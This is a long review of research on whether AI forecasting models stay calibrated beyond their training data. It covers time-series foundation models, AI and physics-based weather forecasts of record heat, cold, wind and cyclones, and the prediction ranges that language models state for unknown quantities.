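On patents, every model was overconfident, and the pretrained models' average gap was between 15 and 26 points. These series are monthly, so 64 steps cover more than five years, a much longer period than in any other dataset. The longer period may partly explain the overconfidence, but one dataset is not enough to establish this.

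Adler and colleagues tested 256-step forecasts on the four datasets with long enough series. All the models that fed their predictions back in as inputs were overconfident. With branching and short blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low. Longer blocks reduced the problem because they need fewer rounds of feedback, and the trajectory method was better calibrated than branching. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feedback, tended to be better calibrated and were not clearly overconfident. Much of the long-range overconfidence therefore seems to come from the feedback rather than from distance in time alone.

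### Errors that averages hide

Adler and colleagues pooled all the forecast steps in their main results. Pooling can hide overconfidence that appears only as a model extrapolates further into the future. For example, if 90% intervals contain every outcome at early steps but only 80% of outcomes at later ones, they can still have 90% coverage overall.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much calibration error pooling results across time steps hides. For 14 pretrained models tested on 55 benchmark datasets, the error was 40% larger on average when it was calculated at each step separately and then averaged.

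The error also grew with the length of the forecast. These results come from the 21 datasets that had short, medium and long tasks, with errors in percentage points:

| Average number of steps | Error with all steps pooled | Average error per step | Error at the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 491 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| 737 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

Part of the rise in the last column is automatic, because a longer forecast has more steps at which a large error can occur. The average error per step doesn't have this problem, and it still doubled. The measure doesn't show the direction of the error, so we can't conclude from it that the intervals became too narrow.

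Calibration can also vary between forecast steps for reasons other than distance. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, one model had a pooled error of only 0.8 points because larger errors cancelled out over the two-day forecast. Its coverage rose and fell with the time of day and was off by up to 38 points. The errors would not have cancelled out for someone who needed a range only for the morning rush hour.

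Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile, instead of the expected 10%. The researchers found similar patterns in other models and datasets, with high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low.

The earlier finding that these models are not systematically overconfident does not extend to every model in the larger benchmark. Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, which both studies tested, had pooled errors of about 5 points. But Sundial, which Adler and colleagues did not test, was badly overconfident, with 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes. A version of TabPFN that treats forecasting as a table problem, predicting rows dated later than any in its context, ranked ninth of the 14 models on pooled error.

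### Why a later date is not a new regime

A forecast with a longer horizon is further from the last observation, but the process behind the series may stay the same. A structural break, such as a new law or a factory closure, changes that process. No model can predict a break if the history contains no sign of it. But if its training series contained enough breaks, a well-calibrated model could still widen its intervals slightly to allow for how often they usually occur.

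Average calibration is weak evidence of whether models become less certain when they extrapolate. Suppose 2% of forecasts involve a break, and the 90% intervals miss the outcome in all of them. If coverage is 90% in the remaining cases, overall coverage falls only to 88.2%, which would look like a good result in either study.

The review data include an accidental example, because the test period, February 2020 to June 2021, included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pretrained models still had an average error of only 1.2 to 1.5 points. But each forecast used the latest 512 hours of data, about three weeks, and looked only 64 hours ahead, so the new pattern would soon have been part of the history. The few forecasts made just before a sudden change would have had almost no effect on an average over 360,490 forecasts.

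A direct test would change the data-generating process at a known point after the history ends and compare coverage before and after the change. Neither study does this, and Adler and colleagues leave the effect of changing conditions to future work.

The benchmark series may also resemble the training data. Adler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, none of the models had trained on their datasets, except for two that had trained on the shop sales. However, a new series can still resemble the training data if it follows the daily and weekly cycles that are common in training collections. Adler and colleagues included glucose and heart rates partly for this reason. On glucose, the models' point forecasts were poor, but their average calibration error was only 3 to 5 points. For most of the models, the intervals were about as wide as the usual spread of the readings, reflecting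 how little the models could predict. This is encouraging evidence about an unfamiliar kind of series, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a process that changes.

There is indirect evidence that calibration drifts over time even in ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* adjusted each model's percentiles using a fifth of its forecasts and tested the adjustment on the rest. The pooled error fell by 67% when that fifth was chosen at random, but by only 37% when it was the earliest fifth, which is what a forecaster would have to use in practice.

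## Weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Unlike the time-series benchmarks, weather forecasting provides many thousands of cases beyond the historical range, each with a forecast made in advance and an outcome a few days later. In 2026, researchers used such cases to debate whether AI weather models can predict heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the local record.

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern its motion. An AI weather model learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then feeds its own output back in to forecast further ahead. Its training data usually comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The physics-based forecasts in these studies come from the European Centre for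 Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces a single high-resolution forecast called HRES and an ensemble of 50 runs.

### Forecasts that fall short of the records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They counted each grid cell and time separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

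The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also forecast fewer records than occurred. HRES had much less bias. The results for 2018 were similar.

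Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. Any extrapolation needs an assumption about the unseen region, and a physics-based model has one because its equations still apply at record temperatures. The researchers expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same data. If a model cannot produce values above the old record, its prediction intervals cannot contain them either, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on those intervals.

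### Why even a perfect forecast looks too low

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each forecast temperature as a single number. They are trained to keep the average error small, so the best forecast is near the middle of the possible temperatures. The actual temperature is higher or lower than this partly by chance, and the hottest outcomes are mostly cases where chance raised the temperature.

Testing only on those cases is called outcome selection. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) proved that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low for cases selected this way. For a given forecast situation, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the shortfall.

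A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, reports it as the best guess, and gives a 90% interval of 1.645 either side. Across all cases, the best guesses have no bias and the intervals have 90% coverage. Sorting the cases by outcome gives a very different picture:

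| Outcome | Average best guess | Average shortfall | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 31% |

When the outcome is 4, the predictable part and the noise contribute 2 each on average. The forecaster could only have known about the predictable part, so its forecast is on average 2 too low. This shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, much like the errors that Zhang and colleagues found, yet this forecaster has no cap and will predict 4 whenever the predictable part is 4.

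The example also produces fewer forecast records than actual ones. If the old record is 3, the outcome exceeds it in 1.7% of cases, but the best guess does so in only 0.13%. The full forecast gives a new record an average probability of exactly 1.7%, which matches how often records occur. Grouping the cases by forecast instead of outcome would also remove the illusion, because whenever the best guess is 2, the outcomes average 2 and the interval contains 90% of them.

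The shortfall grows faster when noise makes up more of the variance. Here noise makes up half of the variance, so the shortfall grows by half a unit for each unit of outcome. If noise made up a tenth, as it might for a forecast two days ahead, the shortfall would grow by only a tenth of a unit. A shortfall that grows much faster than noise can explain would therefore still be evidence of a real limit.

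### What outcome selection leaves unexplained

Outcome selection explains why the AI models' forecasts look too low on records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES did better. A second forecaster with the same information might report one randomly chosen possible outcome, as a single run of a perfect physics-based model would. When the real outcome is 4, these reports also average 2, because the luck in the simulation is independent of the luck in the weather. Their typical error (the root mean square) is 2.3, which is slightly worse than the 2.1 for the best guess.

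For heat, part of it came from predicting too many records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. The Zhang in question is the lead author of the original study. In this table, false alarms are the share of forecast records that did not happen:

| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms, heat | Heat records forecast per one observed | Wind records missed | False alarms, wind | Wind records forecast per one observed |
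|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred. Averaging the error only over records that occurred favors this overprediction because it ignores false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster judged only after disasters does best by always predicting one. Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. One also counted false alarms, and the other used only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES scored better in both.

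Those checks leave open what counts as the true temperature. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues compared the main AI forecasts with ERA5 and the HRES forecasts with HRES's own starting analysis, an estimate of the weather at the moment a forecast begins. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for daily use against the HRES analysis, and HRES won there too. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and changed only the yardstick. These are typical errors two days ahead on one fixed set of records, which they identified with ERA5:

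| Records and yardstick | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, measured against ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Heat, measured against the HRES analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind, measured against ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind, measured against the HRES analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For both heat and cold, the models most closely tied to the comparison data did best. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records regardless of the comparison data. The original finding therefore holds up best for wind, although the AI models did better against ERA5 on the wind records that both they and HRES had forecast.

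### Scores that count false alarms

A fair test has to focus on extremes without choosing cases by their outcome. Threshold-weighted scores do this. They build on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that compares, at every possible value, the forecast probability of staying at or below that value with what happened. The threshold-weighted version adds up the differences only above a threshold, such as the old record:

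$$\text{score} = \int_{\text{record}}^{\infty} \left(\text{forecast probability of at most } z - \mathbf{1}\{\text{outcome} \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The last term is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, the score covers every case, including days when no record was broken.

Suppose the old record is 40 °C and that, in a certain weather situation, the temperature reaches 42 °C in 30% of cases and 38 °C in the rest. Three forecasters would score as follows:

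| Forecast | Score if it reaches 42 °C | Score if it reaches 38 °C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of 42 °C, 70% chance of 38 °C | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Certain to reach 42 °C | 0 | 2 | 1.40 |
| Certain to reach 38 °C | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

The honest forecast has the best average over all days, but someone who looked only at the days with records would prefer the forecaster who always predicts 42 °C. The Brier score works similarly for forecasts of whether a record will be broken. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not.

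These scores suit forecasts that state probabilities. For forecasts that give single numbers, the ranking of models depends largely on the choice of score. Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error that penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. By this measure, HRES was the worst model at longer lead times and Aurora was generally the best, the reverse of the ranking on observed records alone. When they separated the information in the forecasts from the forecasts' calibration, they found that the models' forecasts contained roughly equal amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

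An earlier comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every model in the same way and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including for records. But it recalibrated the models on the same data it used to test them, so the results show how informative the forecasts could be rather than how informative they would have been to a user at the time.

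### Ensembles on the records of 2022

Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible futures instead of one average. Researchers train some directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and others to turn random noise into plausible weather. Two studies from October 2026 tested such models on record-breaking weather without recalibrating them.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined heat over land in 2022, from half a day to five days ahead. They compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of its GenCast with the physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The last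 two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the final one shows the improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble:

| Forecast | Records above every ensemble member | Records observed per one forecast | Improvement for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
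| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The figures for missed records can be misleading because they come only from cases in which a record was broken. In the earlier example, the outcome would exceed every member of a perfect 64-member ensemble in only one case out of 65 overall, but in about a third of the cases where the outcome is 4. An ensemble can also miss few records by predicting too many, as the corrected physics-based ensemble did. WeatherNext 2 also had a slightly better chance of reaching an extreme value because it had 64 members, while the physics-based ensemble had 50.

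The ratio of observed to forecast records avoids this problem by using every case. For every 100 records that the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, 148 occurred, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext 2. A model with a hard cap at the old record would have given new records zero probability, so these two AI models clearly had no such cap for heat. They were also well calibrated on how far the temperature would exceed the record when it did.

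In the July 2022 heatwave, all the models made similar forecasts for London four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the physics-based ensemble's forecasts narrowed around a temperature that was too low. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 of its members were below the actual temperature, while the AI ensembles still gave values near it a substantial probability.

The results here also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. In 2022 ERA5 had 622,799 records and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The figures in the table use the HRES analysis, which the AI models had been fine-tuned on. Against ERA5, the AI models' ensembles were much too narrow in general, and most of their advantage on records disappeared. For forecasts three days ahead, which fall when it is night over most land, the physics-based ensemble even had the better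 Brier score for records.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better test, because no model had trained on them directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, since a forecast for a grid cell can't capture everything at one station, but a user at that station would still have had no forecast as high as the value recorded.

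### Going further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the AI advantage survives as the margin grows. They measured depth beyond the record in units of local variability, where one unit is the typical year-to-year variation in that month's most extreme value. They tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The records came from ERA5 for 1979–2021. The table gives the four models' range of improvement over the physics-based ensemble in threshold-weighted CRPS:

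| Variable and lead time | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two units beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

In two-day wind forecasts, three of the models did 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble. GenCast-mini did 29% worse, and 37% worse for winds two units beyond the record. In ten-day forecasts of winds two units beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 did about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen did better than the ensemble throughout.

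Most of the AI models' growing advantage for heat comes from days without a record, so it is not strong evidence of successful extrapolation. At two days and two units, the physics-based ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many heat records as occurred in ERA5, and the AI models did better because they raised fewer false alarms. On the heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. There were only 28 such records, counted by grid cell and time, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

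This seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records. The two studies used different reference data, grids and record periods, and looked at different distances beyond the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of the AI models' growing advantage may come from the choice of reference data. ERA5 defines the records, and models trained on ERA5 share its slight biases, while the physics-based ensemble has different ones. When they measured against the HRES analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, but mostly became better than it further beyond that record.

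The results for cold are more convincing because the AI models did better on the record-breaking cases themselves. On the 203 cold records at a two-day lead time and two units, all four models had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38, about half the ensemble's 0.74.

A model can beat the physics-based ensemble and still give the wrong probabilities. For heat at two days and two units, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast about two-thirds as many records as occurred, while U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast more than twice as many. For wind at ten days, WeatherNext 2 forecast 5.3 times as many records as occurred, and GenCast-mini 6.9 times as many. The errors go in both directions, so the models are not simply overconfident or underconfident about extremes.

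Running an older AI model many times does not fully make up for its having been trained to give a single forecast. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from FuXi, GraphCast and a third model by slightly changing the starting weather. This narrowed but did not close the gap with the physics-based ensemble and with an AI model trained to give probabilities. The choice of model mattered more than how they changed the starting weather.

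According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now evaluating probabilistic AI models as well.

### Whether a local record is really extrapolation

Britain first recorded 40 °C in July 2022, but such temperatures are routine in many other places, and a global model's training data includes all of them. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out more generally that an event without precedent at one location may have many precedents in the whole training sample.

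A record is also an unusual outcome, but the model's input, the state of the atmosphere a few days earlier, may have been ordinary. An unfamiliar input may also lead to no record. In the worked example, the perfect forecaster's interval is as wide before an outcome of 4 as before an outcome of 0. Good forecasts of records therefore don't show that a model becomes less certain when its input is unfamiliar, and neither ensemble study measured whether it does.

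Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. If a place had already beaten its old record in 2019, a "record" in 2022 could be well within the range of the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021, which avoids this problem for WeatherNext 2. GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018, so some of those records could already be more extreme than anything it had trained on for that place.

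Both studies also cover a single year of forecasts. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but that any such limits do not currently make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. They suggest retraining the models on data without extreme events.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues had already done this with FourCastNet, a single-forecast AI model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For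 comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but the strong storms left in.

They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. Each version had five networks with different random starting weights, and each network ran from 51 slightly different starting states, so each version produced 255 forecasts per storm.

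For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the forecasts from the two comparison versions fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Across all 20 storms, none of its forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

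The model failed this direct test of the report's question. Sun and colleagues note that it predicted a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one and gave no sign that the forecast was inaccurate. A forecaster looking at the spread of the 255 runs would have felt safe ruling out a Category 5 storm. Selecting storms by their outcome can't explain the failure, because the comparison versions were tested on the same 20 storms. The model was about as accurate as those versions on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so it was not worse in general.

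The experiment covers one fairly old model that was not trained to produce a spread. Its 255 runs all share the same gap in their training data, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. A model trained on the CRPS might give a stronger storm a higher probability, though it would have no examples of one to learn from. Newer models do well when their training data includes strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally.

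One generative model went beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates the rainfall of whole storms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. Many of the generated storms were longer and more intense than any in the training data. But the developers had set the model to produce an extreme storm, so the test shows that it can generate one when set to do so, while a forecaster also needs to know how likely such a storm is.

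### Transfer from other places

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean at a time. The model could still predict many Category 5 storms in that ocean because it had learned from those in the other, though it did less well than with all the data. Strong low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Their pressures were just as low, but different physical processes drive them.

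The flood in Dubai in April 2024 was a natural test of this kind of transfer. About 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city, and rainfall in the training data for that area had never exceeded 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres five days ahead, and it predicted 44 one day ahead.

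Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that region. It could extrapolate from weaker local storms, or it could draw on storms of the same kind that were at least as strong but happened elsewhere, which they call "translocation". The training data contained many such storms across the northern hemisphere.

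To tell the two apart, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres and left the local data unchanged. If the model had been extrapolating from local storms, the cap should not have affected its forecast for Dubai. Instead, the forecast dropped to just above 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its overall accuracy across 72 other dates in 2024 barely changed.

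This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms in other places, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. Capping the rainfall hides the strongest examples, but it also teaches the model that powerful storms never produce more than 30 millimetres of rain. Even a model that could extrapolate would learn that rule. Removing those storms entirely, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered retraining GraphCast from scratch too expensive.

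They also looked at the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each brought 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a storm of 126 millimetres. Sun and colleagues take this as a further sign that the model cannot extrapolate, since it forecasts even rare events inside its training range poorly. They attribute part of the shortfall to the model blurring small-scale detail. But these five storms were chosen because they turned out to be the heaviest, so even a forecast that correctly predicted the average outcome would have been too low for them.

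## Ranges that language models state for unknown quantities

Researchers usually can't measure how far a question is from a language model's training data, because users can ask about almost any quantity and developers rarely publish their training text. With weather models, researchers can check whether an outcome goes beyond the record, because these models forecast the same few variables everywhere. For language models, they use imperfect stand-ins for this distance, such as the difficulty of the question, the size of the answer, the obscurity of the facts, or whether the event happened after the training data ended.

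### Three ways to get a range

Suppose someone wants a language model's 90% range for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. They can ask the model to state one, look at the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text as it begins its answer (token probabilities), or ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A stated range is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model how people talk about their confidence, but not how often that confidence is justified. The figures that models give are consistent with this argument. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models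 in one test were multiples of 5%, as people's often are, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

Token probabilities depend on what the model has already written. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the answer token will almost certainly be C, however doubtful the reasoning was. This may explain why two results seem to conflict. Michael and colleagues had models reason first, and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, had a model answer with a number straight away, and found that token probabilities gave much better coverage than stated ranges.

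Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates the distribution of a model's numerical answers from its internal activity, without repeated sampling. This distribution still describes the model's own answers, so it can also be narrow around a wrong value.

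*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning, which estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, from the confidence it states afterward, which estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right. A model that solves a type of problem half the time should state 50% confidence beforehand, but it could reasonably state 95% after finding a solution that checks out.

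### Rough estimates and the perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues tested the ranges that language models state using FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a science competition, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The models had to give the lower and upper ends of each range as whole powers of ten. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and cheap by 2025 standards. On average, ranges that should have contained 99% of the answers contained about 65%.

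Asking for more confidence barely helped. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Requested level | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 test questions, the small differences in the middle column are probably due to chance. The ranges from token probabilities, in the last column, had better coverage, but their interval score at the 90% level was worse than that of the stated ranges (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better). Their scores were better at 95% and 99%, where the score penalizes misses more heavily.

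Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the flat coverage. They suppose that the model's training and reasoning imply a sensible distribution for the answer, but each reply draws on only one slice of it. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, but its position varies randomly between replies. The model then treats the slice as the whole distribution and cuts off its tails.

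If the full distribution is right, coverage should equal the requested confidence level multiplied by the size of the slice. With a slice of 65%, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% would give coverage of 59%, 62% and 64%, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results. Coverage with that slice could not exceed 65% at any requested level.

Researchers could also test the hypothesis by combining many replies. If the slice moves from one reply to the next, different replies should reveal different parts of the distribution. A researcher could ask a model for a 90% range 100 times, then build a new range from roughly the fifth-lowest lower end to the fifth-highest upper end. Epstein and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a range built this way approaches the correct 90% range as the number of replies grows. They do not report trying it on a model.

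An earlier study of the same model casts doubt on the hypothesis. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo for ranges at five levels, from 60% to 95%. Overprecision is the psychologists' term for excessive certainty that one's answer is accurate. The study used nearly 7,000 questions with numerical answers. GPT-4o-mini's coverage, without instructions to reason step by step, was:

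| Requested level | Financial reports | Medical exams | General exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

A fixed slice can't produce this pattern. On the medical questions, 60% coverage at the 95% level implies a slice of about 63%, which would give about 38% coverage at the 60% level. Coverage at that level was actually 60%. A simpler explanation is that the model largely ignored the requested percentage, in which case its perfect calibration at the 60% level on these questions was a coincidence.

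Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested confidence level and the length of the range. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because they pooled questions with answers from single digits to trillions. Differences in scale that large would hide any widening on individual questions, but they don't affect coverage.

They also combined several replies to the same question, though not in the way that the tunnel hypothesis requires. Using the lowest and highest values from nine replies as the ends of a single range raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage to 82% on the medical questions and 85% on the general ones. Any method that widens ranges will raise coverage, so this doesn't show that the replies came from slices of a correct distribution. On the financial questions, the combined ranges still contained only 55% of the answers.

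The financial questions may be the closest to a test of unknown quantities. They ask about figures in particular companies' reports, but the published prompts don't include the reports, so a model would often have to guess. GPT-4o-mini gave wider ranges for these questions than for the general exams. The typical width was roughly 0.6 of the range's larger end, as in 40 to 100, compared with about 0.3 on the exams. This widening was far too small to maintain coverage, which fell from 68% on the exams to 18% on the financial questions.

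*OpenEstimate* (2025) found similar results with a wider range of models. It asked leading language models of the time for full probability distributions over statistics from real datasets. These distributions were often no better in accuracy or calibration than estimates from a handful of samples from the same population, and were often worse.

### Forecasts of numbers in the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. Its 1,000 questions were drawn from news articles, and their answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. All the models tested had documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a median and a 90% range.

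None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than older ones, so later models may have narrowed the gap further.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still missed 32% of the outcomes, so its forecasts were often in the wrong place, which was a problem as well as narrow ranges. GPT-5.1's ranges covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4's but had a better interval score because they were closer to the outcomes. The researchers calculated this score on logarithms so that questions with large answers would not dominate it.

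Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, giving them background information but no search tool. All three models widened their ranges as the requested level rose, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further below that level. When no level was requested, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who asks for "a range" without giving a percentage will therefore probably get an even narrower one.

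More reasoning had mixed effects on coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1's peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort.

Coverage also varied with the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. Still, every model tended to give relatively wider ranges where its errors were relatively larger.

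The design behind each pattern has a weakness, and the size of an answer is a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is, so both patterns are less direct evidence about extrapolation than they appear.

#### Grouping questions by their answers

Qin and Andriushchenko grouped the questions by their true answers, which nobody knew when the models made their forecasts. Answers in the highest group are therefore more likely to have turned out larger than anyone could have expected. This is the same outcome selection that made even perfect weather forecasts look too low for record heat.

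The size of the effect depends on how predictable the answers are. Suppose the typical answer is 100 and the predictable part of the answers varies with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. If a perfect forecaster could place each answer to within a factor of about 1.6 (one standard deviation), its 90% ranges would contain just under 90% of answers near a million. If it could place each answer only to within a factor of 10, its ranges would contain 82% of them.

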